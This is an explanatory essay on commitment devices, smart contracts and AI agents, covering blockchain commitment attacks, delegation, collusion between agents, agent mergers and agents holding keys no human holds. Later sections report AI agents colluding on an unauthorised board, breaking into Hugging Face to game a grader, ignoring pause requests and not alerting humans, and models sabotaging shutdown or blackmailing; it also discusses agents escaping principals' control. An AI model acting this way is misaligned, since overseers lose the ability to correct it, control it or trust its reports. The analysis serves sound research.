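In the intended application, the vendors are the operators who build successive blocks of a blockchain, and the customer is a user waiting for a trade to go through. Some operators already profit by trading just before and after a user, but others get part of that profit. The contract would let one operator take all of it. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone could carry out the attack today, partly because most blockchains offer only limited instructions. They published it as a warning about blockchains with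 more capable contracts.

### Games that commitments cannot upset

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) look for games in which such attacks are impossible. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make commitments, in any order, does not change its equilibrium payoffs.

In their simplest example of a game that fails this test, one player has a coin and the other can set off a nuclear catastrophe. Nobody would believe a bare threat to set it off, but if the second player can commit first to doing so unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over.

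Two contracts with the same purpose can differ. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published designs for escrow, in which a contract holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In one design, the seller of a digital file publishes the file's hash, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the file against the hash, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

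Suppose the file costs $100 and is worth $150 to the buyer, and each deposit is $20. The seller commits first and threatens to send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing even a correct delivery. The buyer would gain $50 from an honest sale, $30 if it falsely disputed a correct delivery, and nothing if it received the wrong file, so it complies and loses its deposit. The seller receives the same amount as in an honest sale, so the attack works only under the paper's assumption that a player with nothing to gain will still choose to hurt the other.

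The other design settles disputes through an oracle that is sometimes wrong. A seller that provoked a false dispute might lose the case, so it has no reason to make the threat. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient.

Testing every design this way is impractical because checking games in general is PSPACE-hard. A computer can still quickly check any game with two players who see all earlier moves.

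A third player can sometimes defuse a threat. Suppose A threatens B with a move that would hurt B only because C would then respond harshly. If C has already committed to responding mildly whenever A makes this threat, B can ignore the threat. In Landis and Schwartzbach's example, this works when C commits before A but fails when C commits last, because by then C is only choosing its own move, and everyone knows it prefers the harsh one.

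### Auctions, fees and votes

Blockchains themselves run on games of this kind. Each block has limited room, so users bid for a place in the next one. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, show how one user could make the bidding collapse. (Their "side contract" is any contract that a player deploys to act for it in another game.)

Suppose users A, B and C compete for two places, which are worth $6, $10 and $14 to them. In an ordinary auction where all three know these values, B and C each bid just over $6 and win. If C can commit first, it commits to a tiny bid provided A and B commit to even smaller ones, and to its usual bid otherwise. C then gets a place almost for free, while A and B enter a lottery for the other.

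| | Value of a place | Gain in the auction | Gain if C commits first | Gain if A commits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | $6 | $0 | $3 | $6 |
| User B | $10 | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| User C | $14 | $8 | $14 | $7 |
| Operator's income | – | $12 | about $0 | about $0 |

B complies with C's plan because a 50% chance at $10 is worth $5, more than the $4 B would gain in the auction. If A valued a place at only $4, B could win the auction for about $4 and gain $6, so B would refuse the plan.

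User A would lose an ordinary auction, but it too can take control by committing first. It threatens to bid just over $10 unless the others enter the lottery. Carrying out the threat would mean paying $10 for something worth $6, but the contract makes the threat credible. If A carried it out, B would get nothing and C would gain only $4, so both prefer the lottery. In the last column, C is worse off than in the auction, although Landis and Schwartzbach describe the attack as good for every user and bad only for the operators.

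The attack also works in larger auctions if the users' values are not too spread out. With 300 users, 200 places and no minimum fee, it works if the highest value is less than 2.99 times the highest value among the 100 users the auction would shut out. The leader can loosen this condition by giving free places to some of the users with the highest values. On Ethereum, a major blockchain for smart contracts, users pay a base fee that the network destroys and can add a tip for the operator. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack also works against this fee system.

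The proof assumes that users know each other's values, which in practice they can only estimate. Users could protect the operators' income by committing not to comply, but only if enough of them did so before the attacker deployed its contract.

A related attack targets the votes that keep Ethereum's record in order. Every 12 seconds, one operator may propose a block, and a committee votes for the latest block it has seen. Each voter receives about a quarter of its reward only if the next block includes its vote. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) considers a proposer who tells the previous committee to vote against the newest block and commits to leaving out the votes of any members who disobey.

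A voter never earns less by obeying the attacker than by disobeying, and Sarenche and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the attack succeeds. The newest block then drops out of the record, and the attacker can take over its transactions and the profit from ordering them. In other equilibria, enough voters refuse together that the attack fails. These failures are no longer equilibria in a stronger version of the attack, where the attacker controls several proposers.

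Replacing one block would earn the attacker an estimated €170 extra, or 56% more than the usual reward. If the largest group of operators replaced one block for each block it proposed, it could collect almost €234,000 a day. These figures are calculations of possible profits, and the results about auctions and popsicles are proofs about models, so none of them are records of attacks.

Sarenche and colleagues propose that the next committee, instead of the next proposer, should decide whether votes arrived on time. A proposer could still commit first, but it would no longer control the reward that made its threat effective. Unlike a counter-commitment, this remedy does not require anyone to act before the attacker. It would make blocks about 14% larger.

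### Threats and mistakes

Criminals already use ransomware to encrypt victims' files and demand payment to restore them. A victim who doubts that the files will be restored has less reason to pay, so Hammond and colleagues expect ransomware to become more effective if criminals can credibly commit to restoring the data. The researchers also expect coercion with AI-controlled weapons to become more frequent if actors can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands.

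A commitment can also harm the agent that makes it. Hammond and colleagues mention the American restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp some people blamed for its bankruptcy. Customers could adapt to the offer, but the company was bound by it. An agent that commits to being generous faces the same risk from any rival that can still adapt.

The most serious cases are threats carried out by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack incapacitated its leaders. The system was meant to deter an attack, but a false alarm could also have triggered it, and people would then have had little chance to stop the retaliation.

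Keeping a human in charge does not fully solve this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but chose to trust it. Removing the human, though, would make the threat more credible. Hammond and colleagues add that in a large network, a few commitments could trigger a cascade of others.

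A threat meant to deter an attack can also provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the sealed letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack, but it can fail if an enemy can read the letter and has already committed to striking if it contains that order. Including the order would then start the war it was meant to prevent, while omitting it would leave the country exposed to attack.

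Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of commitment AI agents may make in dangerous settings, and designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate fairly. They also favour ways to build trust that are less useful for making threats, such as permanent identifiers that let agents earn a reputation. An agent could still earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards.

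### Revealing strength without revealing weakness

Some fights start because one side underestimates the other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies whether agents could avoid such fights by committing to share private information under agreed conditions. In its example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory. The first offers a split, and the second accepts it or fights.

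Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country loses 0.1 by going to war. The second country would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only it knows which. It would accept a share equal to what it expects from war, which is 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The first country believes there is a 20% chance that the second is strong.

If the first country offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the other is weak and gets 0.2 from war when the other is strong, for an average of 0.68. It therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in five. Each war leaves the two countries with 0.2 less in total.

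A strong country could prove its strength by admitting a rival's inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the rival could then attack. The strong country may therefore prefer to reveal nothing, even if that leads to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that can read the other's. A country's device reveals its information only if the other side's device is committed to doing its part of the deal, which can include not attacking the weak point. If one side submits a different device, the other reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each side at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, including every such outcome that wastes nothing.

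They also describe a program that does this by simulation. It builds on Oesterheld's grounded Fair Bot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. If the largest possible payoff is 1, a rival can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 by deviating, which is about 0.02 when ε = 0.01 and 0.23 when ε = 0.1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that they assume a lot. Each side must be able to verify what the other reveals, and the programs must be readable without giving away the secrets they protect. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Today's AI systems and human institutions don't have these abilities.

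The theorem also assumes that both sides submit their devices at the same time, so it doesn't cover a rival who commits earlier. If the first country has already committed to offering 0.2 or going to war, proof that the other is strong comes too late to change the offer. Conditional disclosure removes mistakes about strength, but the devices can support many different splits, so two sides that both use them may still make incompatible demands.

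### Making a failed threat less costly

Agents could agree to make the crash less harmful instead of preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. The agents keep their original demands and change only what happens when those demands clash, so they don't have to agree on a fair split.

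One version uses a surrogate goal. Suppose a criminal's agent threatens to erase a bicycle maker's order records unless the firm pays $10,000. The firm gives its own agent the extra goal of protecting a worthless digital token, making it as willing to pay to save the token as the records. If destroying the token is less risky for the criminal, the criminal will threaten the token instead. The firm pays as often as before, but when it refuses, it loses only the token.

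Another version is a renegotiation program, which makes the same demands as the agent's original program. If those demands lead to a conflict and the other side also uses a renegotiation program, each program proposes outcomes that would be better for both sides. They adopt one if their proposals match.

Renegotiation is "safe" only if the agents' demands stay the same. Suppose it reduces the loss from a crash in Chicken from 10 to 2. If agents go on committing one time in ten, both benefit. But if p is the chance that the other agent commits, committing is now worth 1 − 3p and waiting is still worth −p, so committing is better whenever p is below 0.5. If both agents adjust to this, each commits half the time and both end up worse off, averaging −0.5 compared with −0.1 when crashes were worse.

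The agenda covers this danger and considers two ways to state the condition that an agent will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. The first requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side actually takes part, and the second that they not depend on whether the agent expects it to. How agents would apply such conditions in practice is still an open question.

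It is also uncertain whether each agent would choose to take part. The agenda reports that DiGiovanni and co-authors found conditions in 2024 under which agents would each prefer the same renegotiation procedure, one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. The result relies on assumptions about what agents believe and what they can verify, some of which the agenda aims to relax.

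Here too, the firm gains nothing from valuing a token if the criminal's agent has already committed to attacking the order records. The agenda notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, so agents may have to race to adopt them. It also leaves open whether agents would still have enough reason to use safe Pareto improvements if one of them moves first.

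The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use these methods by default, but worries that someone will rule them out by mistake before then. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them. Developers could also rule them out with a rule that looks sensible, such as forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval. Under that rule, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve it. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human. But the system might then have to judge for itself whether consulting a human was impossible, which is a lot of power to give it for a rare emergency.

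## When agents' deals work against their principals

Neither bicycle maker can cancel the $40 pact. A firm may have given up that power so that its rival would rely on the firm's agent. Or the two agents may have written the deal themselves and left out a cancel function. Economists have studied the first situation among people as delegation and the second as collusion between employees.

### Why a principal might lock itself out

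Suppose a bicycle maker needs 10,000 battery cells. Each is worth $50 to the firm and costs the supplier $30 to make. The supplier makes one final offer. A firm that bargains for itself will accept anything below $50, so the supplier asks for $49 and the firm gains $10,000 on the order. The firm could instead leave the decision to an agent with instructions to refuse any price above $35. If the supplier sees the instruction and believes it will stay in place, the most it can charge is $35, and the firm gains $150,000.

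Now suppose the firm can rewrite the instruction at any time. The supplier asks for $49 anyway. The firm gets $10,000 if it rewrites the instruction and nothing if it doesn't, so it rewrites it. The supplier expects this, so the instruction has no effect on the price.

Promises have a similar weakness. Suppose the two bicycle makers employ human buyers and want both buyers to keep to $40. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation gives each firm 3, so each firm promises its buyer a fixed bonus whenever the firm gets at least 3. A buyer who outbids the rival raises the firm's payoff to 5 but gets the same bonus, so the buyer has no reason to do it. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that if everyone can see the agents' contracts and nobody can change them, delegation can support any efficient outcome that both principals prefer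 to an equilibrium of the original game. The result depends on an assumption about which equilibrium the agents will choose.

The scheme fails if a firm can add a private letter that pays its buyer more when the firm earns more. The rival can't react to a letter it can't see, and the firm does better with the letter whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore write one, and both buyers defect. Michael Katz found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that, in the simplest case, principals who use agents under hidden contracts reach the same Nash equilibria as principals who play for themselves, though there are exceptions. For an AI agent, the private letter can be a single line in its prompt.

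A firm can't rewrite a human negotiator's contract alone, but the two can agree to rewrite it, which weakens the contract as a commitment. Suppose the negotiator earns a bonus only if the price is $35 or less. If the supplier asks for $49 and the negotiator refuses, the negotiator gets no bonus and the firm gets no cells. Together they would gain $10,000 by dropping the contract and accepting the price, so the firm can offer the negotiator a share of that to accept.

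Mathias Dewatripont showed in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) that such a contract can still bind if the two sides have different information. Perhaps accepting $49 would cost the negotiator $8,000 by damaging his reputation for toughness, and only he knows the amount. If the firm guesses too low and offers him $5,000, he refuses and the old contract stands, although changing it could have left the two of them $2,000 better off in total.

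The supplier has to judge how likely the contract is to give way. If it asks for $49, it earns $19 per cell when the contract gives way and nothing when it holds. If it asks for $35, it earns $5 per cell either way. It will offer $35 only if it thinks the contract has at least a 74% chance of holding.

An AI agent doesn't create this friction. It has no bonus to lose, and the firm can change its instructions in seconds without its consent or anyone else's knowledge. A counterparty that wants to rely on the agent will therefore ask for proof that the firm can no longer interfere with it. A firm that wants to bargain hard will offer that proof without being asked. It might run the agent in a TEE that accepts no updates, or give the agent keys that no employee holds.

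Locking out the firm may not be enough if the developer can still update the agent. The supplier then has to worry about the developer's wishes as well as the firm's, and the firm may not know that the developer has this power. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, discuss "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge.

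A firm that gives up the power to override its agent also accepts losses it could otherwise have prevented. If a shortage raises the price to $38 everywhere, the agent will keep refusing offers until the factory runs out of cells, and no manager can stop it. If the supplier has irrevocably set its own agent to refuse anything below $45, the two firms will never trade, and together they will lose $200,000 in possible gains. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying such cases as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. The bicycle maker at least chose this risk and could weigh it against the $150,000 it hoped to gain.

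### Side contracts between subordinates

A principal has no such choice about a side contract, a deal between agents that their principals did not write and may not know about. Jean Tirole gave the standard analysis in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an employer, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the worker. The supervisor can hide the evidence but can't forge it.

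Suppose a bicycle maker hires a contractor to repair a machine. A hard repair costs the contractor $10,000 and an easy one costs $6,000. The firm can't tell which it is, so it pays $10,000 to be sure the work gets done. It also hires an inspector, and if the inspector proves the repair was easy, the firm pays only $6,000. The contractor would therefore pay the inspector up to $4,000 to keep quiet.

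The firm can prevent this by rewarding the inspector for proof. The size of the reward depends on how much a bribe is worth to the inspector compared with what it costs the contractor. The contractor may have to pay in favours that the inspector values less than cash. Each also has to worry that the other will take the benefit and not deliver, because no court would enforce the deal. If these problems mean that the inspector values a bribe at only a fraction k of what the contractor spends on it, the firm has to offer a reward of k × $4,000.

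| Value of k | Reward the firm must offer | Firm's net saving when the inspector proves a repair was easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $3,600 | $400 |
| 1 | $4,000 | $0 |

In Tirole's analysis, the employer can do no better than to set rewards that give the subordinates no reason to collude. The possibility of collusion can therefore cost the employer money even if nobody ever pays a bribe. The better the subordinates could enforce a side contract, the more the employer has to pay to keep them honest, and when k = 1 the inspector saves the employer nothing.

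In a series of papers beginning in 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied colluders who also keep secrets from each other. Suppose the firm offers the inspector $800 for proof. The inspector doesn't know whether silence is worth $4,000 or $1,000 to the contractor, and considers both equally likely. The contractor would always pay $1,000. If the inspector asked for $4,000 instead, the contractor would pay half the time, and the inspector would otherwise collect the $800 reward, for an average of $2,400. The inspector therefore asks for $4,000, and half the time the deal fails and the firm gets an honest report.

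To find the most that colluders could achieve, Laffont and Martimort imagined a neutral third party who collects information from both sides, proposes a side contract and enforces it. The third party was a modelling device, since people who collude at work rarely have anyone like that.

### What smart contracts and readable code change

A smart contract could do part of the third party's job. If the contractor and the inspector used AI agents, the contractor's agent could lock up a bribe that goes to the inspector's agent only if the firm pays the full $10,000, so neither would have to trust the other. This would move k towards 1 and the firm's saving towards zero.

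The contract would still need data on what the firm paid. That is easy to get if the firm pays from a known blockchain address. If the firm pays by bank transfer and keeps inspection reports confidential, the contract needs an oracle, and the firm gets some of the protection that a secret ballot gives against vote-buying. A public blockchain would also give the firm a record of the side contract, although the firm might not be able to tell whose agents controlled the addresses.

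Readable code could also help the colluders agree on a price. If the inspector's agent can read how much the contractor's agent values silence, it can ask for just under $1,000 when the contractor's agent will pay no more than that, so the deal no longer fails half the time.

Readable code could even make a bribe unnecessary. Duclaux and colleagues describe collusion between agents as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to report the other. Suppose a firm has two agents check each other's work. An agent cooperates by staying silent about the other's misconduct and defects by reporting it. To encourage reports, the firm might raise the payoff for being the only one to report from 5 to 50.

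If both agents run DupocBot, the larger reward makes no difference. An agent that switched to reporting would never collect the 50, because the other agent's DupocBot would find no proof that it would stay silent and would report too. Each would then get 1 instead of the 3 they get by colluding. To stop the collusion, the firm would have to give each agent more than 3 when both report. The agents might not need to read each other's code in full, since cooperation also emerged under partial transparency in experiments by Duclaux and colleagues.

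This argument assumes that agents choose their own programs, but in practice a firm or its developer usually chooses them. If the firm can secretly rewrite one of the two agents, the other agent can't rely on that one to stay silent. The power to make secret changes cost the firm $140,000 in its negotiation with the supplier, but it protects the firm here. If the firm gives up that power to satisfy a counterparty, its agent also becomes a more reliable partner in side contracts.

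The theory also requires agents to have goals their principals don't share. A human inspector can spend a bribe, but money is useful to an AI agent only if it helps the agent pursue some goal. Such a goal might come from gaps in the agent's instructions, from its training or from a shadow principal. Without one, the agent would have no reason to accept a bribe, however well a contract enforced the deal.

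### Merging instead of trading

Agents could also merge instead of dealing with each other as separate parties. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company serves its interests.

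Dai suggested that AI systems could merge without this drawback. They would build a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each system values each outcome), then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each side would need to verify the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

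Suppose the bicycle makers' agents merge into one AI that gives weight w to the first firm's payoff and 1 − w to the second's. The merged AI values mutual cooperation at 3, defection by only the first firm at 5w, and defection by only the second at 5(1 − w). It therefore chooses mutual cooperation when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If w is 0.7, it has the first firm defect alone, because it values that outcome at 3.5, and the second firm gets nothing. Merging makes enforcement unnecessary, but the agents still have to bargain over the weights, and either might rush to commit to a demand first.

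AI systems that can modify themselves could also each adopt the combined goal without building a successor. Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so. Mergers of this kind might stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left.

A merger would be worse for the principals than the $40 pact, which puts only $100,000 of each firm's money at risk. In a merger, each agent would hand everything it controlled to a system that also served the rival firm and took instructions from neither firm.

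The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws, as retired people do in a country that respects their property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on those laws to protect them.

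Dai's other conclusion was that an AI system people can shut down or change could apparently not merge with one that people can't control, or can't control in the same way. Suppose the first bicycle maker can shut down its agent but the second has given up that power. If the first firm could also shut down the merged AI, the second firm's agent would have left its goals at the first firm's mercy. If nobody could shut it down, the first firm would have lost its control. Dai expected the ability to coordinate to be an important part of an AI system's competitiveness. If so, firms would have another reason to give up control of their agents.

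The argument has weak points. A new AI may be easier to verify than an existing one if it is a short program written from scratch. If it is a neural network, both sides can watch its training and confirm which weights it produces, but as Hadfield and Koh note, they still can't be sure what it is optimising. The agents could limit the damage by transferring their assets in stages, but the new AI might handle the first tenth well and still misuse the rest.

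Agents may also not want to merge. The idea assumes that they have fairly stable goals. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave as if they maximise expected utility, but also work that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. An agent with stable goals might adopt different ones if others would then treat it in ways that better served its original goals. But an agent that wanted only what its principal wanted would merge only if that served the principal. And merging may offer agents little extra if they can already back their promises with deposits.

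If agents did merge, their principals might try to reprogram them. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Those tests did not involve deals between agents, but they are a reason not to assume an agent would comply.

### Collusion without enforcement

The theory of side contracts treats enforcement as the colluders' main difficulty, but some AI systems collude without any enforcement. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which pricing algorithms that learn independently settle on prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

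One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives. In a simulated financial market, an algorithm that lost money through bad luck while trading aggressively might then avoid aggressive trading, until all the algorithms traded cautiously with no agreement to enforce. In such cases, though, the algorithms' owners may profit at the expense of customers or other traders.

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at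 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for a way to make the automatic grader pass them anyway, and most hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the grader worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others.

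One agent promised to carry out an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to go ahead, writing "please honor commit". The first agent was reluctant, but reasoned that continuity and fairness favoured going ahead, and apparently did. The other agent could apply only social pressure, because it had no deposit to seize and no code that would carry out the experiment if the first refused.

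Another agent had proposed a different kind of risky experiment and prepared to run one itself. Minutes before finishing its task, it decided that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit to the group and cancelled the experiment, with no penalty for withdrawing.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could ask others to hold off or could veto a plan, and many complied. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents ignored requests to pause, and agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help. These offers were the closest the agents came to trading favours, but an agent that received help could still refuse to return it.

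Cryptography played a small part. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys, and the group sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had published the key, not that the sender would keep any promise in it. At least one agent seems to have relied on a signature without checking it.

None of these arrangements was a binding deal, so other factors must explain why the agents cooperated. One is that they mostly wanted the same thing. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

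The agents also often had little to lose by making sacrifices. Many believed that the grader would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer by illegitimate means. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An agent that has nothing to lose by cooperating isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it doesn't need a contract to cooperate.

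That doesn't explain all the help, because some agents took risks while they still had a lot of time and computing power left. Duclaux and colleagues write that ending a run for others appeared individually irrational. OpenAI believes the collaboration began as a side effect of training models to work together on shared tasks. In rare cases during training, agents communicated through improvised channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

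The agents' silence is closer to Tirole's problem. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. Some saw no way to report the problem or thought that reporting was not their job. OpenAI had not assigned any of the 1,200 agents to inspect the others, but nobody had to bribe them to keep quiet.

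This evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and caught those agents making errors. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records reviewed dated from July 7 or later. A later group of agents sent many more signed messages, which the investigators did not study.

We can also learn little from the case about agents with opposing interests, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model with similar tasks. The two bicycle makers' agents might come from different developers, and each could win a larger share of the cells by outbidding the other, so they would have much more use for a deposit or readable code than copies of one model would. Banning binding deals might therefore stop rivals from colluding but do little to stop copies that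 already share a goal.

OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time during the incident, and no deal prevented it from doing so. But its security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was too late for a shutdown to prevent the break-in.

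## AI agents that hold keys no human holds

Suppose a manager at the first bicycle maker discovers the $40 pact and wants to end the firm's agent's part in it. If the agent runs on the firm's computers and the firm has a copy of its key, the manager can switch the agent off and withdraw any money it has not yet committed. The manager may not be able to do this if the firm sealed the key in a TEE to convince the supplier that nobody could interfere, or if the agent rented and paid for a computer elsewhere.

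### What an agent needs to carry on

To keep carrying out a deal against its principal's wishes, an agent needs a signing key that nobody else can use, a computer to run on, money to pay for the computer, and a model that decides what to do next. Someone could interfere with the agent through any of these.

A blockchain accepts any payment that carries a valid signature, so a manager with a copy of the agent's key can empty the agent's address at any time. For the agent to have sole control, its code must create the key where no person can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide such a place. Anyone can read what a public blockchain stores, so an ordinary smart contract would expose the key.

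The chip's manufacturer can't switch the agent off, but it vouches for the chip. If the manufacturer announced that the chip's software was no longer secure, the agent would keep running, but a careful rival would stop relying on the chip's attestations.

A TEE also cannot stop the machine's owner from turning the machine off. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, and their equipment sometimes fails. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other trading platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. An agent might avoid relying on one company by renting from a network of independent hosts, but these networks can be much smaller than they look. io.net, for example, lists 327,000 devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

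Running costs can be low. If an agent's computer costs $300 a month and the agent sends 48 questions a day to a company's model at 2 cents each, it spends about $329 a month, so $10,000 lasts two and a half years. The model company can still stop the agent by closing its account.

If an agent runs an open model on rented chips, the developer can't take the model away, because it has already been published. But if the chips cost $20 an hour, $10,000 lasts only about three weeks. The agent then needs a steady income, and it depends more on whoever rents it the chips and whoever issues its money.

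Most agents pay in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The main issuers can freeze these tokens. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours Bitcoin, gave 36 language models 9,000 scenarios with open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and Bitcoin for long-term saving in 79%. Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, though an exchange can refuse to convert it.

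### Truth Terminal

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created and gave an account on X. In July 2024 it asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the request was for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case it became less able to earn. Andreessen gave it $50,000 of bitcoin on July 9, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

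That October an anonymous developer created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT. Truth Terminal promoted it, and the price rose sharply. The chatbot's wallet, which held 1.93 million of the tokens, was soon worth more than $832,000.

In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the chatbot of that name autonomous and say it generates its content independently. But Protos reports that Ayrey, its creator, has said it runs semi-autonomously and often relies on human discretion. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes a post in which he says that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a trust.

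Truth Terminal asked for a computer, a better model and money, but Ayrey kept the key. If the chatbot had made a deal he disliked, he could have moved the funds. A trust would have changed which people held that power without giving it to the chatbot.

### An account sealed for a week

Outsiders could not check whether Ayrey let the chatbot do as it liked. Developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which builds software for ordering blockchain transactions, set out to remove this doubt with an agent called TEE_HEE. It started on October 29, 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the developers locked themselves out of the agent's X account.

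1. The developers gave the program an email account with no recovery options. The program replaced the password with one that it generated inside a TEE.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the sealed email address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions, so the developers couldn't get back in by another route.
4. The TEE produced an attestation that contained the account's name. Anyone could compile the published code and check that its hash matched.

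The agent then posted every 30 minutes. It also had an Ethereum address, which was much easier to seal because the program only had to create the key inside the TEE and never release it. An X account needs all these steps because X, unlike a blockchain, lets people recover lost passwords.

Nous Research writes that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that standard, TEE_HEE did not own much, because several parties could interfere with what it depended on.

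| What TEE_HEE depended on | Who could interfere |
|---|---|
| X account | X, by suspending it, and the developers after seven days, when the program was set to reveal the passwords |
| Ethereum key | Nobody, as long as the TEE kept it secret |
| Computer | The developers, who could unplug the only machine |
| Attestation | Intel, which vouched for the chip |
| Model | OpenRouter, the service that passed the agent's questions to a model |

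The developers chose the seven-day limit as a safety measure. Their proof showed that they weren't writing the posts themselves, but they acknowledge that they had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

TEE_HEE showed that developers can give up control of an account and prove it to strangers. A firm could use the same method to show that no employee can move its agent's deposit. But the TEE_HEE agent couldn't have kept running against its developers' wishes, since they could have unplugged it at any time.

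### Wallets that still answer to people

Since then, companies have mostly worked on making it easier for agents to pay. In October 2025 Coinbase launched Payments MCP, which lets language models create wallets, add funds and make payments in response to plain instructions, according to *AI Agents and Crypto*. A standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins for each request. Another, ERC-8004, sets up registers on Ethereum where agents can list their identities and reputations. Allen and colleagues point out that recording this information on a blockchain doesn't make it accurate.

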